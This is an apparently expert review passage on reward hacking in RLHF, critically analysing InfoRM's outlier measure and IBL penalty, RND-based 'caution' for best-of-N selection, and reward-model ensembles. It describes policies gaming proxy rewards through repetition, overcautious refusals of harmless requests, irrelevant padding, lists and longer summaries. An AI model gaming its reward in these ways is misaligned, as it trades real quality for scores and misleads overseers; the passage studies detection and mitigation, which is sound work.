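The 2024 paper measured outliers with the Cluster Separation Index. To calculate the index, it grouped the policy's answers into clusters, multiplied the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT answer by the number of answers in the cluster, and added up the results. While a policy trained against a standard reward model on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared in the plots. But the index does not assess individual answers, and its value depends on how many answers are included.

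The extended paper replaces it with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the proportion of the policy's answers flagged as outliers. To compute MOP, Miao and colleagues pass a set of SFT answers through InfoRM and calculate the mean and covariance matrix of their compressed features. They pass the policy's answers through the same model and find each one's squared Mahalanobis distance from the SFT mean. If the SFT features are Gaussian with d dimensions, the squared distances of SFT answers follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives every policy answer a p-value, the probability that an SFT answer would lie at least as far from the mean. The team flags answers with p-values below 0.01.

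With 128 dimensions, the test flags any answer at a distance above about 13.0 (a squared distance of about 168). A typical SFT answer is at about 11.3, so the margin is narrow. The test should flag about 10 of every 1,000 answers from an unchanged SFT model. A MOP of 30% would therefore mean that nearly all the flagged answers reflect a real change in the policy's output.

Two footnotes in the paper complicate this reading. One explains that the team makes the SFT features approximately Gaussian by discarding SFT answers that fall outside a high-probability ellipsoid before the test. The test therefore compares the policy with the SFT model's more typical answers. If the features were already Gaussian, this would do little harm. Discarding the outermost 5% and refitting would raise the share of ordinary SFT answers flagged from 1% to about 1.4%. The filter has a larger effect when the features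 have heavy tails. If one SFT answer in ten lay far outside the ellipsoid, the test would flag nearly all of them, and the SFT model itself would have a MOP near 10%.

According to the other footnote, the team first applies an unspecified "locality-preserving mapping" to the compressed features. Such a mapping rearranges points while trying to keep close neighbors together. The footnote reports that this makes hacked answers easier to distinguish as outliers. That helps detection but undermines the p-value, because the mapping need not preserve the distances between groups, and a nonlinear one can make Gaussian features non-Gaussian. Some mappings also depend on all the points supplied. With one of those, an answer's p-value would change with the other answers in the batch.

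The 0.01 threshold is therefore a cutoff on a distance score rather than a known false-alarm rate. Developers could estimate the actual rate by running held-out, unfiltered SFT answers through the same steps and counting how many the test flags. The paper's curves suggest that the rate is tolerable, since MOP stays low early in training, when the policy is still close to the SFT model. Even an accurate p-value would measure only how unusual an answer is for the SFT model, not how likely its reward score is to be wrong.

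### The IBL penalty and its link to pessimism

The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. In what Miao and colleagues call information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularization, PPO maximizes

r(x, y) − γD(x, y)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance of the answer's compressed features from the SFT mean, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the usual pessimistic score, with distance as the uncertainty estimate. The team computes the mean and covariance once, before training begins. After that, each answer takes on the order of 128², or about 16,000, multiplications, compared with AdvPO's 17 million for a 4,096-entry hidden state.

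A KL penalty penalizes rewording an answer in a style that the SFT model rarely uses, even if the content is the same, whereas IBL does not penalize the rewording as long as the compressed features stay the same. The team reports that GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from InfoRM with a KL penalty in every comparison on four base models.

The team came to IBL through the outlier plots, and then argued in an appendix that it is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which optimizes a policy against the worst reward function that the data still allow. The argument resembles AdvPO's. It assumes that the score is linear in the compressed features, w · s, and that the true weights w* lie in an ellipsoid around the trained weights ŵ:

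(w* − ŵ)ᵀ P (w* − ŵ) ≤ B

Here P is the sum of (s⁺ − s⁻)(s⁺ − s⁻)ᵀ over the preference pairs. Using differences improves on AdvPO's matrix M, which includes each answer separately.

The next step gives much of this advantage away. The team assumes that the two answers in each pair are independent draws from the SFT model and that the compressed features average zero. The cross terms in P then cancel on average, leaving P ≈ 2Σ, where Σ is built from the SFT answers one at a time. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the worst possible score for an answer, apart from a constant factor in the penalty:

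ŵ · s − √B √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Finally, the team replaces s with s − μ inside the square root, where μ is the SFT mean. This makes the root a Mahalanobis distance and the whole expression the IBL objective, with γ in place of √B.

The two answers are probably not independent, because they respond to the same prompt and will have much in common. If a feature's values in the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be under independence. The data then constrain the weight on that feature far less than Σ implies, and the penalty understates the possible error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The fluent pairs that caused trouble for AdvPO are the extreme case, with a correlation of 1.

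The experiments also depart from the assumption about where the answers come from. The team fine-tuned its SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, but took its preference data from Anthropic HH, which contains answers from a different assistant. InfoRM's score isn't linear either, since a neural network computes it from the compressed features. The derivation also doesn't include subtracting μ, which has no effect if the features average zero. If they don't, the approximation P ≈ 2Σ already doesn't hold.

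One line of the proof treats the worst case for the policy's average answer as equal to the average of the worst cases for single answers. The average of the worst cases is generally more pessimistic, and Zhang and colleagues exploit this difference in AdvPO. The appendix shows that IBL has the form of a pessimistic penalty and when it would be one, but it doesn't show that γD bounds the reward error of a real InfoRM model. The team chooses γ by tuning, and 0.1 works best.

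### Four models and fifteen datasets

The evidence comes from policies that Miao and colleagues built from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic HH and optimized the policies with equal numbers of its helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They collected answers from the SFT models and the optimized policies on 15 datasets, including general instructions, trick questions, factual quizzes and unsafe requests. GPT-4 labeled some of the optimized policies' answers as hacked.

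The team first plotted the compressed features with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbors stay close. They report that in all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the policy's normal answers mixed with the SFT answers, while hacked answers lay apart. Gaps in a t-SNE plot can mislead because the method does not preserve long distances. The histograms of Mahalanobis distance also show hacked answers much farther out than normal ones, and they are better evidence because the team computed the distances in the full compressed space. The paper compares the answers only in plots, without an AUROC or a false-positive rate, so it's hard to tell how many normal answers a useful threshold would flag.

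In the earlier study, Miao and colleagues varied InfoRM itself, testing three sizes of compressed vector and three values of β. They still found hacked answers among the outliers on harmlessness prompts. They had trained the policy against a standard reward model and used InfoRM only to analyze its answers.

With Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked answers from the other two groups. Euclidean distances for the three groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly every answer. This is only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that hacked answers deviate in directions where SFT answers hardly vary, and that only Mahalanobis distance magnifies those directions.

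This also casts some doubt on the idea behind the test. Training pulls each answer's compressed features toward a standard normal distribution. If the features of the SFT answers as a group had ended up close to that distribution, their covariance matrix would be close to the identity and the two distances would be nearly equal. On this dataset they clearly differ. The pull toward a standard normal is therefore weak support for the pessimism argument's assumption that the SFT features average zero.

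The claim that the feature space must be reshaped depends on a comparison with a standard reward model. In both papers, Miao and colleagues plotted the same kinds of answers in a standard reward model's feature space and found them more scattered, with both hacked and normal answers among the outliers. They conclude that outliers are linked to hacking only in InfoRM's compressed space, and that MOP and IBL work only there.

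This conclusion is hard to reconcile with AdvPO's results, in which a distance-like score from an ordinary reward model closely tracked the rising reward gap. Both findings can be true, because AdvPO's correlations describe averages over a training run, not single answers. The two studies also used different reference answers, and one tested for failure with a gold model while the other used GPT-4's labels.

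But the evidence that this is unique to InfoRM's space is thin. It consists of plots of the standard space, with no histogram of Mahalanobis distances to compare with InfoRM's. In InfoRM's own space, one distance measure worked and two others failed, so a disordered plot of the standard space doesn't show how well Mahalanobis distance would work there. A fair test would measure Mahalanobis distance in the standard space, and also after reducing the standard features to 128 dimensions by some ordinary method, to see whether the bottleneck itself matters or only the smaller number of dimensions.

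### What GPT-4 counted as hacking

All the detection results depend on labels from GPT-4. The team gave it a prompt and an answer and asked whether the answer had any of three faults: severe repetition, overcautious refusal of a harmless request, or long stretches of irrelevant content. They took the list from earlier papers on reward hacking. In one example, a policy answers a question about odd Christmas traditions and then adds sentence after sentence of good wishes for the season and the new year. In another, it gives advice on soil for cacti and then moves on to instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

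*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach when one label is much more common. If only 5% of answers were hacked, calling every answer normal would be right 95% of the time. The judges were also confirming that an answer had one of the listed faults, not that the reward model had overrated it. GPT-4 did not see the proxy reward, so a rambling answer counted as hacked even if its score was low.

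The larger concern is that the list covers answers that look odd and omits errors that look normal. Endless good wishes are rare in an SFT model's output, so almost any reasonable measure of unfamiliarity should pick them out. But Fein and colleagues found that reward models also overrate wrong answers stated with confidence. Such an answer isn't repetitive, evasive or off topic, so GPT-4 would have labeled it normal, and the histograms would count it among the normal answers whatever its distance. The labels therefore test whether the distance finds conspicuous failures, but not how many inconspicuous ones it misses.

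The energy loss study gives another reason to think that the labeled answers are easy to find. Its measure is much simpler and comes from the policy instead of the reward model. For each token, Miao and colleagues sum the absolute values in the hidden state entering the policy's final layer and subtract the same sum for the state leaving it, then average this "energy loss" over the answer. Among answers labeled with the same GPT-4 protocol, hacked ones had distinctly higher energy loss than normal ones on several models and datasets. If one such number can separate the groups, their separation in InfoRM's space is weaker evidence that the bottleneck helps. But the scattered outliers in the standard reward model's space suggest that not every measure can separate them.

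A gold reward would have allowed a more direct test, but the team acknowledges that the extended study had none. The simulations in the 2024 paper did have one, so the team could have plotted each answer's distance against its reward error, including answers with no visible symptoms. They used the gold model only to label the preference data and to compare the policies that different reward models produced.

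To further support MOP's reliability, an appendix to the extended paper tracks MOP during training on all 15 datasets with Llama2-7B and compares the curves with plots of the compressed features. MOP rises when outliers appear in the plots and stays low when they don't. Since MOP counts outliers in that same space, this match confirms that the calculation works but adds no evidence that the outliers are hacked.

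Another appendix comes closer to an independent check because MOP can be compared with GPT-4's judgments of overall quality. MOP rose late in training when either β or γ was below 0.1, and for both parameters, GPT-4 most often preferred the policy's answers to the SFT model's at 0.1. Stopping a run when MOP rose also improved the policy's win rate. These results make MOP a promising guide to whether a training run is going wrong. However, they involve one base model and concern whole policies, so they are weaker support for using the distance to decide which individual answers to penalize.

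## The view that prediction error on reward model features can replace a density estimate

IBL relies on a single Gaussian, which can miss an unfamiliar answer that lies between clusters of familiar ones. Yu and colleagues avoid fitting a distribution. They train a second network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers, then subtract its error on each new answer from the reward. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards game-playing agents for prediction error.

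### From a bonus for novelty to a penalty

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) developed this technique, known as RND, for video games in which points are rare. A target network has random weights that never change, and a predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on screens the agent has already seen. The predictor's squared error is small on familiar screens and larger on new ones, so adding the error to the game's own reward draws the agent toward places it has not visited. In Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

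Burda and colleagues checked that the error reflects familiarity by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had lower error on new images of that digit.

Caution changes the target as well as the sign. Yu and colleagues take the first ten layers of the frozen reward model as the target network, so its output is the hidden state h(x, y) at that depth. The predictor P reads the same prompt and answer and produces its own guess at h. It trains on answers that the policy gives to ordinary prompts, which nobody has to label, by minimizing the squared distance between guess and hidden state. Both networks then stay fixed, and each new answer gets the score

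r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − h(x, y)‖²

The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward, because the predictor has to run on every answer. AdvPO and IBL need only a matrix product.

Prediction error can indicate low density because training corrects the predictor only where there are training answers. Suppose the target computes 3a + 2b from two properties of an answer, and the predictor's random starting weights give a − b. If b is zero in every training answer, training moves the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at −1. The predictor then matches the target when b is zero and is off by 3b otherwise. This holds whether the values of a follow a bell curve or fall into several clusters, so the method needs no Gaussian assumption.

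The example also shows how prediction error differs from a density. The predictor is exact at a = 1,000 even if no training answer had a above 10. A linear predictor can detect new directions, but not extreme values along familiar directions or gaps between clusters. A nonlinear predictor such as a neural network may also make errors in those places, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Prediction error can also be high for reasons other than novelty. Burda and colleagues point out that a predictor may be too simple to reproduce its target, which RND can avoid by giving both networks the same architecture. The predictors that worked best for caution were simpler than their target, so some of their error may reflect how complicated an answer's hidden state is, even when such answers are common.

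### An earlier dispute over the same reversal

Researchers had already tried to turn novelty bonuses into penalties in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot test new ones. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, argued that such an agent should avoid whatever an exploring agent would seek out. They first tried RND as the penalty, but on data from a simulated walking robot, its errors on random actions were hardly different from its errors on recorded ones. They switched to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and its reconstruction errors did separate the two groups. They suggested that RND had worked in games because even a random network extracts meaningful features from images, which might not be true of the numbers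 that describe a robot's movements.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test and got the opposite result. RND distinguished recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The only relevant difference they found in the earlier team's code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target, but they could not confirm that the original experiments used this setting.

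Even so, agents trained with the penalty performed badly. Nikulin and colleagues then removed the reward and trained the agent only to reduce the penalty, but it failed with most designs of the target network. On a toy problem, the penalty's gradients were noisy and pointed toward familiar actions only near those actions. Changing how the target network combined the robot's state and action fixed the problem. The average score on locomotion tasks was then 85.2, compared with 84.4 to 85.7 for three ensemble methods.

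The repaired method may be less stable than these figures suggest. Nikulin and colleagues reported a score of 31.3 with a spread of 0.1 on a task with a hopping robot, but *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) quotes a separate evaluation of the same method that gave 19.6 with a spread of 12.4.

The dispute shows that a penalty can detect unfamiliar actions and still guide training poorly. Best-of-N avoids the training problem because it only ranks finished answers, and it is the only setting in which Yu and colleagues tested caution. They also had some reason to expect that prediction error would work on text. Miceli Barone, Birch and Sennrich had used RND in *Distributionally Robust Recurrent Decoders with Random Network Distillation* (2021) to help a small language model disregard unfamiliar context, which improved its predictions on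 several datasets.

### Choosing among 512 answers

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder math problems from MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

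The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination reaches the highest peak accuracy and then drops only 1.5 points, compared with almost 8 for the reward alone. This is a large improvement, although the figures from Yu and colleagues do not quite support their description of the combination's accuracy as rising steadily with N.

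The method worked best when the penalty counted for more than the reward. The team put rewards and prediction errors on a common scale before combining them, and tried values of λ from 0 to 1. They label λ = 1 as the penalty alone, so λ seems to be the penalty's share of a weighted average rather than a multiplier on it. The best value was 0.8, which gives prediction error four times the weight of the reward. At 0.2, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5%, barely above the 71.2% from the reward alone in that experiment. Pessimism is usually a correction to a score that developers mostly trust, but here the reward acted more like a tiebreaker among familiar answers.

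### Learned features and imperfect predictors

Yu and colleagues also ran ordinary RND, with a random network as the target. At λ = 0.8, its accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. Random features therefore recovered a little over a third of the accuracy that caution recovered at N = 512, but they did not help find better answers, since peak accuracy never exceeded the reward model's own 78.9% at any λ. The team concludes that the target must represent something about the task. A further test on 100 problems fits this explanation. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 77% with two layers of the reward model as the target to 84% with ten, though with so few problems, part of that gap could be chance.

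This result means that the theory behind RND doesn't apply to caution. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues) proves that uncertainty estimates from a scheme like RND never fall below those of an ideal Bayesian method. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected squared error matches the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. Both proofs rely on random targets. With a learned target, the prediction error may still be useful, but neither proof establishes what it measures.

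The other ablation varied the predictor. Two versions copied the reward model's architecture, and four used simpler layers of the same width and number. The copies reproduced the hidden states about twice as accurately (a loss of 0.127, compared with 0.242 to 0.281), but they selected answers less accurately at N = 512 (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the hidden states of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

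Burda and colleagues had anticipated this objection, since a predictor identical to its target would have no error anywhere, but they reported that ordinary training did not generalize that far in their test with digits. Nikulin and colleagues, however, sometimes saw such generalization when the predictor was larger than the target. The evidence from caution is suggestive but limited, because it shows a difference between two architectures and no steady trade-off between low loss and accuracy. Among the four simpler predictors, the one with the lowest loss had the highest final accuracy. Developers therefore can't choose a predictor by its training loss and need to test whether it helps select good answers.

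### Typical answers or accurately scored ones

In these experiments, choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward tended to find correct answers. On BigBench-Hard this method reached 22.9% accuracy, while selection by reward peaked at 17.3%. A randomly sampled answer can't have been correct much more than 17.3% of the time either, because selection by reward at N = 1 is the same as random sampling. Familiar answers were evidently more likely to be marked correct, regardless of their reward. If prediction error measured only how far to trust the reward, selecting by it alone would have no particular tendency to find correct answers.

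The case study suggests why. Each answer had to give the final number after four hash signs. One answer to a problem about laundry confused two quantities, got the wrong result and left out the hash signs. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 answers, and the combined score ranked it 996th. On a problem about a pet shop, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer in the required format 976th, and the combined score ranked it first.

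Yu and colleagues say that caution probably flagged the laundry answer because of its format. In two further problems in their appendix, the favored answer is also correct and properly formatted, and the disfavored one is neither. These examples therefore can't show whether prediction error rises with bad reasoning or only with missing hash signs. The error is unlikely to be high on an answer that contains a multiplication mistake but otherwise looks like all the others.

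The accuracy figures also suggest that the grader rejected many MATH-500 answers for their format. NVIDIA's *Model Information* lists a GSM8K score of 77.7% for this Llama model, close to the results in the caution experiments. But LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* lists 48.9% on MATH-500, while no selection method in those experiments got above 13.6%. Different sampling settings might explain some of this gap, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

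Bad reasoning is even less able to explain the 1.7% on BigBench-Hard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the benchmark's tasks are either multiple choice or graded by exact match. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice tasks alone should beat 1.7%. Most of the responses that the reward model selected probably contained no final answer that the grader could read. GSM8K solutions end in a clearly marked result, so a preference for responses that resemble them would help with this problem even on tasks unrelated to arithmetic.

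Following the requested format is part of quality, and caution learned to favor it without a programmed rule. But a developer who knows the format can check for it directly, so the most informative comparison would be with a baseline that discards badly formatted answers and then applies ordinary best-of-N to the rest. Yu and colleagues compared caution with several other selection rules, including a χ² limit on how far the chosen answers may depart from the policy's usual ones, but not with this filter.

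The combined score's accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, which is further evidence against reading prediction error as reward error. If the penalty were largest on the answers that the reward model overrated most, it should have prevented most of this decline. Many overrated answers must therefore have had prediction errors too small to rule them out. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward model, whose misleading correlations they say dominate on problems much harder than those it was trained on. That is plausible, but a warning about the reward would be most useful on such problems.

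### A guarantee for linear rewards

Yu and colleagues prove that caution can outperform ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a vector y drawn from a Gaussian, the gold reward is θ* · y and the proxy reward is θ̂ · y. The vector space divides into a familiar subspace V and the directions perpendicular to it. The two rewards agree on V, and the gold reward ignores everything outside it. Ordinary best-of-N then obtains a fixed fraction of the highest gold reward available among the N answers, on average:

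1/√(1 + s²)

Here s² is the variance of the proxy's spurious part divided by the variance of the gold reward. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 71% for every N. With a penalty on an answer's distance from V, the loss is at most a constant that does not depend on N. The best available gold reward grows roughly like √(2 log N), so the fraction approaches 100% as N increases. The last step is to show that RND's error approximates the distance from V, much as the error of 3b did in the earlier example.

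The theorem guarantees an improvement eventually, but the N required can be very large. Suppose the gold reward has variance 1 and there are 100 unfamiliar directions, also with variance 1, of which the proxy responds to one with a weight of 1. The bound on the loss is then about 8, while ordinary best-of-N loses about 0.29√(2 log N), so the theorem guarantees an improvement only once N exceeds 10^160. Caution could improve on best-of-N at a much smaller N, but the theorem does not show that it would at N = 512.

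The setting also leaves out the decline in gold reward that caution is meant to prevent. Gold reward never falls under ordinary best-of-N here, because the spurious part of the proxy is independent normal noise, which Gao and colleagues showed can't cause a decline. The setting also assumes that gold reward ignores the directions that make an answer unfamiliar, so an answer can't be good because of what makes it unfamiliar. This assumption rules out the penalty's main drawback, which is that it rejects good but unusual answers.

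The proof also uses a random target network, the version that did poorly on GSM8K. A learned target may respond much more strongly to some unfamiliar directions than to others, so the prediction error may not be proportional to the distance from V. The theorem also assumes that the predictor trains only on answers inside V while the candidates vary outside it as well, but in the experiments the training answers and the candidates came from the same policy. If the theorem's linear predictor trained on answers drawn from the same Gaussian as the candidates, it would learn every direction in which they vary, and its error would be zero on all candidates.

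## The view that disagreement among reward models is the better warning

AdvPO, IBL and caution all infer risk from an answer's features, so each can penalize a good answer for being unusual. An older approach is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and distrust an answer when their scores for it differ. The case for this is that disagreement concerns the reward itself, so an answer that is unusual in a way that affects none of the scores keeps its reward.

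Suppose someone asks why there are tides, and the policy explains them correctly in rhymed verse. The preference data contain no verse, so the answer's features lie at a distance of 90 from the reference mean, compared with an average of 64 for ordinary answers. A distance penalty therefore lowers the score substantially. But four separately trained reward models give the answer 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so the rhymes evidently make little difference to its reward, and a penalty on disagreement barely lowers the score. If the first model had instead given 6.0 because its training happened to attach a large reward to rhyme, the disagreement would be large, but the distance could still be 90, because it is measured in a single model's feature space and can't reflect the other models' scores.

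Disagreement can also flag an answer that looks similar to the training data, if the preference data don't determine its score and the models score it differently. Because separately trained models have separate lower layers, their disagreement can also reflect feature errors, which AdvPO's derivation leaves out.

Reward models don't always agree on harmless answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may be meaningless, because preference training doesn't fix the zero point of each model's scale.

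### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst-case optimization (WCO): the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): mean − λ · variance

When the four scores for the verse are 6.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the mean is 3.0, so one faulty model still raises the answer's score by about a point. The two pessimistic methods give lower scores. WCO takes the lowest of the four, 1.9. UWO subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, and since the variance is about 3.0, it gives 1.5 at λ = 0.5.

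The rules for combining reward model scores require a common scale. If one model scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others, its score is always the minimum, so worst-case optimization (WCO) uses only that model's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

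### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single effective reward. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that the ensemble's scores approximate. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the average reward lower, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the adversary's best result:

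min over Q: E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

To reach this minimum, the adversary multiplies the probability of each score by exp(−r/β) and rescales. If β is very large, changing p costs too much and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives WCO. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expression equals

μ − σ²/2β

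which is UWO with λ = 1/2β.

The scores for the verse show how much the Gaussian assumption matters. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 2.3, between the lowest score and the mean. UWO with the matching λ of 0.5 gives 1.5, lower than all four models' scores. Variance counts a score far above the mean as heavily as one far below it, so a single inflated score can push UWO below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default, because a small ensemble has too few scores to estimate the finer shape of p. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

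The derivation is less helpful for choosing λ. The team uses one β for both the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, but acknowledges that this is a simplification and the two can differ. With a shared β of 0.01, the KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found to work well with UWO in PPO, λ would have to be 50, yet they report PPO runs with λ = 0.1. The mathematics doesn't require pessimism either. A Bayesian version of the argument in the same paper reverses the signs and raises the reward of uncertain answers. The reason to choose the pessimistic version is that policies exploit errors in the reward.

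### Ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a synthetic gold model of 7 billion parameters, which labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. Each ensemble had five proxies, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five shared the same pretrained network and preference data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

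In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single proxy reward model when labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) showed no overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. With noisy labels, variance within the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized the mean, but to only about 1.2 times under UWO. UWO's variance penalty was therefore keeping the policy away from answers on which the models disagreed. Ensembles of four models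 did better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little.

These are large benefits for models that differ so little, but the experimental design favors ensembles. The gold model defines quality, so its own biases don't count as errors. The flipped labels are random, so the five proxies don't all learn the same false pattern from them. Human annotators can have consistent biases, which every member of an ensemble would learn.

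### Ensembles that also differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" takes its five members from different pretraining runs, and a "finetune ensemble" takes all five from the same run.

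The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on TL;DR summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same run were more likely to overestimate the same answers, so a finetune ensemble can agree on a mistake that models from other runs would expose.

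A larger T5 reward model evaluated the chosen answers. On TL;DR, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging scores across a finetune ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and averaging across a pretrain ensemble raised it to 90%. Averaging was usually as good as any pessimistic rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse, unlike in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Much of the benefit therefore came from canceling independent errors, which doesn't require using disagreement as a warning.

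Under reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's scores eventually fell for many single reward models and finetune ensembles, but only rarely for pretrain ensembles. But the larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those data, detected more reward hacking.

Later results with larger reward models also suggest that ensembles delay overoptimization more than they raise peak performance. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a policy with an ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter reward models as a baseline for their own method. The policy's win rate against GPT-4o peaked at step 896 under all three rules, versus step 640 with a single reward model. The peaks were 47.0% for the mean, 47.8% for UWO and 50.3% for WCO, against 49.1% for the single model.

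### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' answers that no ensemble prevented. They found five:

- The assistant began to write lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data contained one, but after training against the pretrain ensemble the share was roughly 50%.
- TL;DR summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
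- On a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Policies trained against the individual members showed the same tendencies. On TL;DR, the annotators had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and every reward model extended that preference far beyond the range of the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. If all four models had given the verse about 6.0, the variance would have been near zero and every rule would have kept the inflated score. This may have happened with AdvPO's small ensemble on TL;DR, whose disagreement fell as the reward gap widened. Eisenstein and colleagues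 recommend methods that explicitly represent how far answers have moved from the preference data, as feature distance is meant to do. Such methods might catch the overlong summaries, but distance would probably miss the list hack too, because a single list is not unusual when 8% of the reference answers contain one.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limitation in a simple model. Let each of J reward models have an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

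variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among the models doesn't depend on their shared error c, and averaging their scores doesn't reduce c. If the shared error and each model's own error both have variance 1, the error variance of the average falls from 2 with one model to 1.2 with five, and adding more models can't bring it below 1. Afrin and Shihab also show that, if the errors are Gaussian with variance v, the winner of a best-of-N search is overrated by at most √(2v log N) on average. At N = 1,000 the bound is 5.3 with one model, 4.1 with five and 3.7 with infinitely many.

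They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error the models share. If verse were worth one point less than everyone assumed, and every model overrated it by one point more, all the scores would stay the same. Detecting the difference requires an outside measure of quality or an additional assumption. Feature distance relies on the assumption that shared errors grow with distance from the data.

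*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), applies the same distinction to the trained policy. They assume that the n members are independent draws from all the reward models that a training procedure could produce, and that the policy is the exact optimum for the members' mean score under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if the policy were optimized against the average of all possible reward models, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble therefore removes reward hacking in the limit if that average equals the gold reward, but if the average is biased, the policy converges to one that exploits the bias. The bound on the gap contains a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so the guarantee is least useful when optimization is strongest. The paper does not test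 the result with actual ensembles.

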